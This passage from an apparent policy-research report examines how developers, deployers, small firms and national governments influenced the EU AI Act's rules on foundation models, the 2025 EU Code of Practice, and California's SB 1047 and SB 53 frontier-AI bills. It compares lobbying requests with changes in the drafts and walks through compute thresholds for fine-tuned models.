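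Parliament's final position, in June 2023, replaced the high-risk label with a separate set of duties for foundation models. Article 28b would have required makers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, for example to health or fundamental rights, and to write extensive documentation and clear instructions so that downstream firms could meet their own duties. Makers of models that generated text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The Lyon company would have had a legal right to much of the information that the alliance said small firms lacked.

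Researchers disagree about whether lobbying worked. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) compares Parliament's text with what its negotiators had first considered, and describes the change as a success for the large developers because Parliament had dropped the idea of high-risk duties for all general-purpose systems. Wang compares the text with the Council's position, which was less strict, and sees Parliament as having resisted the same companies. Voss's objections are another possible reason for the change, since the negotiators needed votes from outside their own groups.

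Pressure from one large developer failed in the short term. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would leave the EU if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat within days. Tudorache told Reuters that he did not expect the Act to become weaker in the short term, and Parliament adopted its position three weeks later.

### The open letter of June 2023

At the end of June, more than 150 people, most of them company leaders, signed an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, the Council and Parliament. They wrote that Parliament's text would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases" and impose disproportionate costs on companies "developing and implementing such systems". They asked for a law that stated broad principles, with an expert body to apply them. But they also wrote that the EU must enforce safety testing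 before new models are released.

The letter's signatories came from both large deployers and model developers. They included the heads of Siemens, Renault, Carrefour and Danone and the chairman of Airbus, René Obermann, as well as Mistral's three founders and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The letter's three initiators were Obermann, the venture capital investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a co-founding adviser to Mistral.

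Parliament's new duties would have applied to companies that made foundation models, so it is not obvious what Carrefour, a supermarket chain, stood to lose. It may have feared higher prices or fewer European suppliers, or its chief executive may have agreed with the letter's argument about competitiveness. Siemens was more likely to develop its own models.

The heads of some small downstream firms also signed, including those of Nabla, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, and Dust, which builds workplace assistants on other companies' models. The SME alliance therefore did not speak for every small downstream firm.

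### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

Mistral was a few months old and had about 20 employees when it became important to the French government's position. It was founded in spring 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), its founders soon met the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act and had dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Cédric O, Macron's digital minister until 2022, had said while in office that Europe needed more regulation of AI, but in 2023 he argued that Parliament's rules would in effect prevent Europeans from building large language models.

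Aleph Alpha was older and had investors such as SAP and Bosch. It met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's summer retreat. In lobbying papers obtained by the campaign group LobbyControl, the company argued that the EU should regulate applications rather than models.

By mid-October the negotiators were discussing a tiered system in which all makers of foundation models would have some duties and the most capable models would also need regular outside checks. In early November, France, Germany and Italy turned against it. The IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reported that France and Germany led the opposition and argued that the rules would harm their own generative AI companies, such as Mistral. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), Parliament's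 representatives walked out of a meeting on 10 November because Spain, which now chaired the Council, no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate.

France, Germany and Italy set out their position in a joint paper, which Euractiv (2023) reported on 19 November. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. According to TechInformed, they wrote that the risks lay in how people applied AI systems rather than in the technology itself. Makers of foundation models would have to publish model cards, which are short documents that describe a model. The Decoder reported in *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* that the codes would cover both large and small makers, so OpenAI and Google would have avoided legal duties along with Mistral.

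Under the proposal, the Lyon company's supplier would have published a model card but faced no immediate penalty if the card was useless. The company would still have had to meet its own high-risk duties.

In the week of the final negotiation, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance objected that self-regulation would shift responsibility to downstream firms, according to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023). It wanted an independent body to assess the very largest models. Its *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that made models, and suggested classifying models as very large by their computing power, end users and business users. The alliance's president even said that regulation should cover models only if they dominated the market. The alliance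 agreed with Mistral about Mistral's own duties but disagreed with the three governments about those of OpenAI and Google.

DigitalEurope and its fellow signatories, who supported limiting the rules to transparency, also appealed to the interests of small firms, so lawmakers heard two incompatible accounts of what those firms needed.

### The deal of December 2023

On 20 November 2023, the Commission proposed a compromise with heavier duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A week later the negotiators still had no agreement on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. They reached a deal in December after about 36 hours of talks, lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in early 2024 that only GPT-4 exceeded this threshold. Other models have since exceeded it,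 so the heavier duties now cover them too.

The deal can be compared with what each group had asked for that autumn:

| Request | Who made it | What the deal contained |
|---|---|---|
| No extra tier for the most capable models | Google | An extra tier |
| Duties for the most capable models only | Microsoft, Mistral | Lighter duties for other models too |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | A public summary of training content |
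| No compulsory checks by independent experts | Microsoft | No such checks |
| Codes of conduct in place of legal duties | France, Germany, Italy | Legal duties |
| Independent assessment of the largest models | SME alliance | No such assessment |
| Lighter rules for small model makers | SME alliance | Lighter duties below the computing threshold |

The alliance did at least as well as Google on this list. The Act's criteria for designating other models as a systemic risk also include the numbers of business users and end users, as the alliance had suggested. But the alliance had taken the idea from an earlier EU law on digital markets, and officials could have taken it from there too. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis was also satisfied.

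### Four explanations of the outcome

#### Lobbying by large developers

Large developers had argued since 2022 that the EU should regulate applications, and the three governments repeated this argument in their paper. Corporate Europe Observatory also obtained emails showing that Microsoft knew about the tier system days before the press did. Microsoft used that knowledge to ask member states to limit the duties to the top tier. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording beside the institutions' versions, the kind of drafting help Hall and Deardorff describe.

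Yet the large developers lost on points they cared about. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed a requirement to disclose copyrighted training material, but the negotiators kept a version of it. The heaviest rules applied to the most capable models, which large developers made.

Large developers may have benefited from Mistral's campaign without having to run it. According to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, many people involved in the negotiations noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less towards the end. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The investment makes the question reasonable but doesn't show that the two companies coordinated in 2023. Microsoft and Mistral also had different interests in the threshold,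 which covered the models of Microsoft's partner OpenAI but not Mistral's.

#### National support for small developers

This explanation best fits the events of November. Mistral and Aleph Alpha gained access to their governments between June and November, those governments then took positions close to the companies' own, and the negotiations stopped. Observers made the same connection at the time. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the reversal to pressure from the three countries' domestic AI companies. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, pointed to Germany's enthusiasm for Aleph Alpha and O's closeness to Macron.

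France's change of position supports this. In 2022, before Mistral existed, France proposed duties for makers of general-purpose AI while chairing the Council, but in 2023 it opposed them. The comparison is imperfect because a Council chair is supposed to find a compromise, so its proposals may not reflect national preferences, and because ChatGPT had changed the economic stakes in between.

It is harder to say how much the companies influenced their governments. In April 2023, officials in the German economy ministry were already advising it to raise its profile on AI because of media coverage. A government that wanted a national AI industry might have opposed Parliament's rules without any lobbying, as Lindblom's theory predicts. The joint paper's wording does not settle the question, because Aleph Alpha, Google and Microsoft had all argued for regulating applications.

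The closest thing to direct evidence of influence is a post by Stanislas Polu, the founder of Dust, after the dinner with Macron. He wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. But he posted this in June, five months before the joint paper, and the quoted words do not mention the AI Act. Dust was also a downstream firm, so the post is better evidence that a well-connected small deployer could reach the president than that Mistral changed the law.

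Meta's document and the letters to the Czechs show that the large developers had channels to national governments. Wang argues instead that Mistral and Aleph Alpha succeeded because they had a channel to their governments that the large developers lacked. National diplomats in the Council do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists, so a lack of public records is weak evidence that the large developers lacked access. Wang found that both groups made the same argument, warning about European competitiveness. The two European firms may have had a better reception because ministers saw them as future national champions.

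#### Lawmakers' own views

Parliament's resistance is the most likely reason the three governments did not get the self-regulation they asked for. Its negotiators kept demanding legal duties through two rounds of lobbying. Voss, who had opposed the stricter proposal in March, also rejected the governments' paper in November and said that even minimum standards had to cover transparency and cybersecurity. His party was in opposition in Germany, which made it easier for him to criticise the government, but his position on transparency did not divide Parliament.

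Both sides also feared having no law at all. Parliament faced elections in June 2024, and Tudorache treated 6 December 2023 as the last possible date for a deal. This deadline gave both sides a reason to compromise. France, Germany and Italy had nearly half of the EU's population but would have needed a fourth government to block the Act in the Council. By the morning of 7 December, negotiators had agreed provisional terms that included summaries of training data, according to the IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*.

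Lawmakers' views better explain why duties on model makers survived than why those duties became weaker. Parliament had wanted stricter rules in June, so the pressure to weaken them in November came mainly from the Council.

#### Pressure from deployers

Large deployers probably had some effect, because ministers would have noticed a letter signed by the heads of Siemens and Renault and the chairman of Airbus. The timing fits, since the letter came before the governments changed course. But Mistral's founders also signed it, and it made almost the same case as Mistral did, so the record doesn't show how much of the influence came from companies that used models and how much from companies that made them.

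The SME alliance's case is easier to separate because it asked for something different, duties on the largest model makers, and the Act contains some. But no known draft, email or statement shows a negotiator crediting the alliance or copying its wording. Tudorache, Benifei and the Green group already favoured such duties for their own reasons, and the alliance's December statement appeared too late to have started the argument. Its earlier campaign may have helped them answer the claim that regulating model makers would hurt small firms. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the negotiators and their assistants whether they used the alliance's material between 2022 and June 2023, when Parliament was writing the duty to document models for downstream firms.

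## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models, 2024 to 2025

The December 2023 deal set out model makers' duties only in broad terms. Makers must document their models and have a copyright policy, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm across society. A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Farrell and Emborg, two policy researchers, count twelve commitments in it: one on transparency, one on copyright and ten on safety and security. The safety and security commitments apply only to models with systemic risk, which 5–15 companies worldwide make.

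Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign have to show this another way. The idea apparently came from the joint paper by France, Germany and Italy, though the final Act used a code to explain legal duties rather than replace them.

### Four rounds of drafting

The Commission's AI Office ran the process, but 13 unpaid experts wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Most came from computer science or AI governance. The AI Office first held a consultation that drew more than 430 responses, then an online opening meeting on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and took comments after each. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

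Unlike the committees that write European technical standards, the chairs of the Code did not have to reach a consensus, so they could adopt a rule that most participants disliked. The number of participants on each side therefore mattered less than how well each side could explain its position to the chairs.

The chairs, who know best why the wording changed, also signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's approval. So outsiders have to rely on the published drafts, companies' lobbying papers and what other participants remember.

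### Who could talk to the chairs

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that draws on lobbying papers and interviews with participants. Other participants did outnumber developers. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, and only a little over 30 of them were on the reported list of companies invited as model providers, 15 of them American.

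However, only those 30 or so companies had their own workshops with the chairs. The other 350 organisations included European companies, representatives of small firms, academics and civil society groups.

| Channel | Model providers | Downstream firms and other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops with the chairs | In every round | One for civil society after the third draft, and a plan for one with downstream industry |
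| Working-group meetings | Yes | Yes, but few could speak |
| Written comments | Yes | Yes |
| Private meetings with the chairs | On request | On request |

Participants in the large meetings submitted questions beforehand on a website and voted on them. The AI Office usually took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat, though some got a turn to speak. COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for users' rights in copyright, had a speaking slot in the meeting on the second draft and also sent written comments.

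A Commission spokesman rejected the charge of favouritism, telling Kroet (*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025) that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim seems to conflict with the Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024), which announced workshops for providers in addition to meetings open to everyone.

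The Commission had a better defence in the law. Article 56 of the Act gives model providers a fuller role than other participants, and only providers have to follow the rules in the Code. They also know most about how their models work. This justifies talking to them separately, but not withholding what they said from other participants, including deployers, who need to know the providers' arguments to answer them. The AI Office promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the minutes never arrived.

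Invitations depended more on a company's role than on its size. Small developers such as Mistral and Finland's Silo AI were invited alongside Google. The Lyon company with the triage tool would have joined the large online meetings, probably through an association.

The short comment periods were difficult for everyone, but harder for firms without policy staff. The 66-page second draft came out six days before Christmas, with comments due on 15 January, and participants had 19 days to comment on the third draft. The chairs, who were 13 volunteers, were also short of time. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), they had received 354 written submissions on the first draft, which they had about five weeks to read.

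Three consultancies and research bodies, Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS, helped by reviewing or summarising some of the written comments, according to insiders. Wavestone also helps French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and CEPS's corporate members included Google, Microsoft and Meta. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about these ties. Deployers depended on written comments more than developers did, so they had more to lose from a bad summary, though the ties do not prove that anyone distorted one.

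The chairs planned extra workshops after the third draft for civil society and "downstream industry", according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). A participant in the civil society workshop said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. It is unclear whether the workshop for downstream firms took place.

Developers may have had a further advantage at the end of the drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in June that a few leading US companies had seen the latest text when others had not, and had met the Commission separately. Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until he retired that year, so he may well have known, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no source for the claim.

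#### Lobbying through national ministries

Companies could also bypass the chairs by lobbying member states, which sit on the AI Board that had to assess the finished Code. Google Germany's entry in the German lobbying register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), lists six papers that Google sent to three German ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. The papers total 130 pages, 102 of them in a single paper. A 20-person company would struggle to produce that much for one government, let alone several.

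Member states had little part in the drafting because the AI Board's group on general-purpose models began work only after the process had started. Google's papers prove that it lobbied and had access in Berlin, but not that the German government passed on any of the requests.

### What changed between the drafts

#### The list of systemic risks

The second draft required developers to assess systemic risks, such as nuclear risks or a loss of human control, but let them choose whether to deal with "additional risks". Google and Microsoft asked for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the systemic risks to the additional risks, and the third draft made that change. A developer would then have needed to check for discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

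The two companies made the request in identical words. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that they coordinated, but they may have copied from the same association's paper. Either way, the dates fit the claim that lobbying caused the change. The change could also have come from the Act's definition of a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities. Much weaker models discriminate too, so a chair who read the definition strictly could have moved the item without being asked.

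*Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*, a paper from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, called the lower rank of fundamental rights in the third draft "unacceptable". It also objected that developers would send their risk documents only to the AI Office, so customers would never learn how their supplier had judged a risk. The institute is a Munich non-profit that works with small deployers and trains staff of start-ups, small firms and public bodies. It hears about their problems directly, but they do not vote on its positions.

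This matters to the Lyon company because its tool might underrate the symptoms of some groups of patients. If the model's maker has tested for such bias, the company can start from the results. Otherwise, it has to find any bias itself, without having seen the training data.

Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final Code gave the critics part of what they wanted. It names four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and must consider risks to fundamental rights when they do.

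Developers did not win every point. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German register, proposed making harmful manipulation optional as well, but the chairs refused. It also proposed making outside testing of models voluntary, and Google had opposed compulsory third-party assessments in the second draft. The final Code still has developers of the most capable models give external evaluators access, with some exceptions.

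#### Copyright

The second draft would have made developers carry out "copyright due diligence" on data sets they got from others. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, sent to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025, asked for due diligence to be subject to "reasonable efforts". The third draft, published 22 days later, required developers to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such data.

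Few requests in the process match a change so closely in wording and timing. The match doesn't prove that the request caused the change, though, because "reasonable efforts" is a stock phrase that any lawyer might choose when softening a duty, and other companies were objecting to the same part of the text. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another unsigned paper from the register, recommended deleting two of the copyright measures on the grounds that they would make developers prove their own compliance.

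The opponents got more than Google had asked for in its paper. The European Parliament's research service notes that the final Code has five copyright measures (EPRS 2025). None of them requires checks on third-party data sets. The rules on model output, however, became stricter. The third draft called for reasonable efforts against infringing output, while the final version requires developers to have technical safeguards and to forbid infringing uses in their terms.

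Deployers did little to counter the developers on copyright. The main opposition came from writers and publishers. The Börsenverein, the German book trade association, complained that the third draft settled open legal questions at authors' expense. Deployers have mixed interests on this issue, because cheap training data may keep model prices down, but a deployer could be the one that publishes an infringing text. appliedAI Institute for Europe called itself "ambivalent" and asked how a downstream firm could report infringing output without becoming liable for it. It also noted that the third draft dropped many of the concessions to small developers in the second draft's copyright section.

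#### Information for downstream firms

Developers and deployers disagreed most directly over documentation. Google's paper opposed disclosing a model's exact parameter count and detailed information about training infrastructure and energy use, saying this would expose trade secrets and create security risks. The unsigned paper on the second draft argued that some details, such as a list of permitted high-risk uses, might confuse downstream firms.

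appliedAI Institute for Europe did not think its start-ups were at risk of confusion. It wanted them to have more: the model's architecture, how the developer managed its data, and energy use. Without these, it feared, a firm with a high-risk product might be unable to comply with the Act. If trade secrets stood in the way, it wanted the chairs to say so publicly.

In response, the chairs introduced a standard form in the third draft, on which developers record facts about their models. Some entries are only for the authorities, and others are also for downstream firms. The institute welcomed the form because it would make models easier to compare, but complained that its start-ups could not see some of the entries. The unsigned paper on the third draft also supported the new transparency section, but recommended cuts to the form. The final Code kept the form and the limits on who can see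 each entry. Downstream firms can request their part of the documentation, so the Lyon company can now compare two suppliers' forms.

Deployers' influence probably does not explain the documentation form. The Act already required developers to inform downstream firms, and the Commission presented the form as a convenience for developers, who could put all the information in one place.

**Large industrial deployers told the chairs that model makers had too many duties.** The BDI, Germany's main industry federation, complained of costly reporting and compliance burdens, "especially for industrial use of AI", in *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published the day after comments on the third draft closed. Google had made a similar point in February, naming carmakers, chemical firms, banks and insurers among those who would suffer. Twelve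 European digital associations also found the draft too burdensome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. A trainer of start-ups, by contrast, told the chairs that model makers disclosed too little.

### The power to refuse

Only developers could withhold their signatures from the Code, and a voluntary code that the leading companies ignored would have embarrassed the Commission. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the final text, that it would not sign, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the large companies, and that the drafters would therefore give them enough to get them to sign.

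Nemitz and Oueslati similarly argued that some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large US companies signed it, and that this let those companies trade signatures for weaker rules. In late June the AI Office planned a workshop for companies on the "benefits of signing", according to an internal document seen by Euronews (2025). This suggests the Office thought companies would need some persuasion to sign.

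Developers' threat to refuse to sign the Code had limited force because the Act would still bind them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. If the Code had failed altogether, the Commission could have written common rules itself, and these might have been stricter. A developer gained most by hesitating until the text was good enough and then signing, which is roughly what happened. According to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*, Google and OpenAI were still studying the text a day after publication. Both signed within a month.

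The US government also backed the companies, and its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to object to the Code. Any softening after that date could be a response to the US government, to the companies or to both. The changes on discrimination and third-party data sets were already in the March draft, so the letter can't have caused them.

A downstream firm can't sign the Code, so it can't gain influence by withholding its signature. It could refuse to buy from a developer that hasn't signed, but the developer would not notice losing a customer that pays €60,000 a year, though it might notice losing Airbus or a large bank. Large employers also have structural power, but in this case they mostly asked for lighter duties on model makers. When Meta explained its refusal to sign in July, it cited a petition from more than 40 large businesses, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's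 New AI Rulebook*.

#### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha (Kroet, 2025). Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). A company that builds on xAI's models still has a legal right to documentation, but xAI has not promised to supply it in the Code's format.

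An older copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 full signatories, and the version online in September 2026 lists 21. Eight small companies, such as Accexible and Lawise, had left and one had joined, while all the large signatories remained. The Commission doesn't explain on that page why the eight left.

### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

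Many downstream firms fine-tune the models they rent or download, which means training them a little further on their own data. If every such firm had counted as the provider of a new model, thousands of small companies would have had to document their models and write copyright policies. The Commission settled whether these firms count as providers in separate guidelines, also published in July 2025.

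A firm becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

If a start-up uses 10²¹ operations to fine-tune a model trained with 10²⁵, it uses one ten-thousandth of the original compute. The limit is a third of the original compute, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over 3,000 times what the start-up used. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs €2 an hour to rent, the fine-tuning takes about 700 chip-hours and costs €1,400. Reaching the limit would take 2.3 million chip-hours and cost €4.6 million.

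If a firm does not know how much compute went into the original model, it uses a third of the legal threshold for that type of model. The threshold is 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

| Original model | Limit for the modification | Share of the limit used by 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.03% |
| 10²⁴ operations, figure known | 3.3 × 10²³ | 0.3% |
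| 10²⁴ operations, figure unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 3% |
| 10²³ operations | 3.3 × 10²² | 3% |

The firm's limit is ten times lower in the third row than in the second only because the developer did not disclose a figure. When developers succeed in limiting disclosure, their customers can therefore face a lower limit. Firms that adapt small open models are also closer to the limit than those that adapt the largest ones, although ordinary fine-tuning stays far below it in every row.

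#### Who wanted the relief

appliedAI Institute for Europe wrote in its comments on the third draft of the Code that the rules for fine-tuning would strongly affect how firms adopt AI. It agreed "in principle" with the chairs that the Code should exempt modified models unless the changes created significant new risks. The chairs had already published that position, so at least these comments can't have been its source.

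Developers also wanted few rules for the companies that adapt their models. In a February paper, Google complained about burdens on sectors that fine-tune models and worried that disclosure duties might extend to fine-tuning by deployers. Stigler's theory would predict this position, since a developer earns money when customers adapt its models.

The relief was also convenient for the AI Office. If even one in ten of the 18,000 organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models had fine-tuned one, the office would have had 1,800 more providers to supervise. The office was already short of staff. Farrell and Emborg report that academics, civil society groups and experts involved in the drafting wanted almost three times as many people in its compliance and safety units. A limit based on compute is also easy to apply, because an official can check one number without testing the model.

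Expert opinion also favoured limiting duties on downstream firms. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the working group on governance, and two co-authors argued for such limits in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. The Commission wrote the guidelines, but worked with the chairs throughout.

Deployers' preference attainment is high, but so many parties were on the same side that this is almost no evidence of their influence. Administrative convenience seems to best explain the form of the rule, since neither the institute's paper nor Google's had proposed a limit based on compute. Lobbying could still have affected where the limit was set. The AI Office consulted on draft guidelines in April 2025, including on duties for downstream providers, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Model Guidelines*. Comparing that draft and the responses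 with the July text could test whether lobbying changed the limit.

The relief disadvantages firms further down the chain. When a hospital supplier buys a lightly fine-tuned model from a middleman, the middleman does not count as the provider of the modified model, and the original developer's documentation describes the model before fine-tuning.

### The Code since August 2026

The AI Office's powers to demand information, examine models and order their withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply first to models released since August 2025, while older models have until August 2027 to comply. After only two months, it is too early to judge whether signatories get gentler treatment or whether complaints from downstream firms have any effect.

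Developers already have a better channel than downstream firms for influencing how the Code is applied and revised. Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code consistently. Downstream firms have the complaints channel, which a firm would use only after something has gone wrong with its supplier. The Code is due for review at least every two years, and by the first review developers will have met regularly with the office that runs it.

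## Frontier AI laws in the United States, 2024 to 2026

California's legislature publishes every version of a bill, and its committee staff record who opposed it and sometimes why members changed it. An outsider can therefore match a company's request to a change in the text more easily than in the EU, where the chairs who drafted the Code of Practice may not explain their choices until 2030.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. New York then revised its law, the RAISE Act, to make it similar to California's.

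| Bill | Models covered | Money threshold | Fine-tuned models | Outside audits | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Training compute worth over $100 million | A firm that fine-tunes becomes a developer from 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if the compute costs over $10 million | Every year from 2026 | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53 as enacted | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Fine-tuning counts towards the 10²⁶ total | None | $1 million per violation |
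| RAISE Act as amended | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely as in SB 53 | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

These texts impose no duties on a firm merely for using a frontier model or building a product on one, so deployers had only an indirect interest in them.

### SB 1047 and the letters about it

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent disasters. Under the final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), a developer could not have begun training a model without a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The developer also could not have released a model with an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The attorney general could have sued for damages as well as fines. For a model that cost $200 million to train,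 the fine could have reached $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

Fine-tuning would almost never have made a small firm a developer. Reaching California's limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have taken about 21 million hours on the chip from the earlier fine-tuning example, and cost $42 million at $2 an hour. The start-up in that example used 10²¹ operations, or one thirty-thousandth of the limit. California's limit was also close to the one the EU chose a year later, which is a third of the original model's training compute, or 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations for a model trained with 10²⁶.

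One clause would have helped deployers directly by voiding any contract term that made people or firms take on a developer's liability under the bill in exchange for access to its products. A 20-person company could hardly have negotiated that protection for itself.

Another part of the bill might have hurt deployers. A copy of a model combined with other software counted as a "derivative", and the developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks of critical harm. A cautious developer might have responded by limiting what its customers could build.

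#### Which letters could have changed the text

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions of the bill from 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. These dates allow a simple hoop test.

In a letter dated 23 July 2024, Anthropic offered to support California's SB 1047 if its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, amended it. The company wanted to remove the attorney general's power to punish companies for poor safety practices before any harm had occurred, and it opposed a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The August amendments largely met both requests. The final text reserved the main fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, although the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to stop. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models replaced the planned division.

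Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. This is unusually direct evidence of lobbying influence, because the bill's author named the company that had asked for the changes. In August, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but still found some aspects "concerning or ambiguous", as quoted in West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

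OpenAI wrote to oppose the bill on 21 August, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. The letter came too late to influence the main amendments, made two days earlier, but it may have had more influence on the governor, who had not yet decided whether to sign the bill.

Google and Meta had opposed the bill in June. Meta argued that it would discourage companies from releasing open models, since a developer could be liable for what others did with them. The final text limited the shutdown duty to models and copies the developer still controlled. But open-source programmers and start-ups had made the same objection, so it is unclear from the wording whose objection mattered.

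The start-up accelerator Y Combinator also organised a letter against the bill in June, backed by more than a hundred founders. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups warned that the liability rules would stifle "Little Tech". They also said that developers could go to jail if others misused their products, a claim the newsletter calls misleading.

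The August amendments added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, the clearest concession to downstream firms in the bill. Its practical value was small because, at the prices above, $10 million buys less than a quarter of the compute at which the rule would have applied. But it did give Wiener a simple answer to critics. West Hawaii Today reports that he defended the bill by stressing that its two cost thresholds would exempt most smaller start-ups.

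### Why the governor vetoed it

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He did not say that the bill would burden start-ups or their customers.

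Taken literally, these arguments support regulating small developers and deployers more. A rule about high-risk settings would cover a hospital's triage tool, whereas SB 1047 did not regulate the tool's maker. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to focus only on AI in high-risk settings. Such a bill would have imposed new duties on many of the firms that "Little Tech" campaigners said they were protecting.

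Both sides nevertheless treated the veto as a victory for industry. Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom publicly. Transformer wrote that the governor had "buckled under industry pressure". Senator Wiener's office pointed out that Newsom's veto message criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Wiener said the veto left companies without binding restrictions.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later is a better guide to why he vetoed SB 1047 than his veto message is. Like SB 1047, SB 53 covered only models above 10²⁶ operations and ignored how customers used them, which were the two faults he had named. It differed mainly in dropping liability for disasters, yearly audits, the shutdown duty and the new board, all of which would have fallen on developers of frontier models. This suggests that the weight of those duties mattered more to him than the scope of the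 bill.

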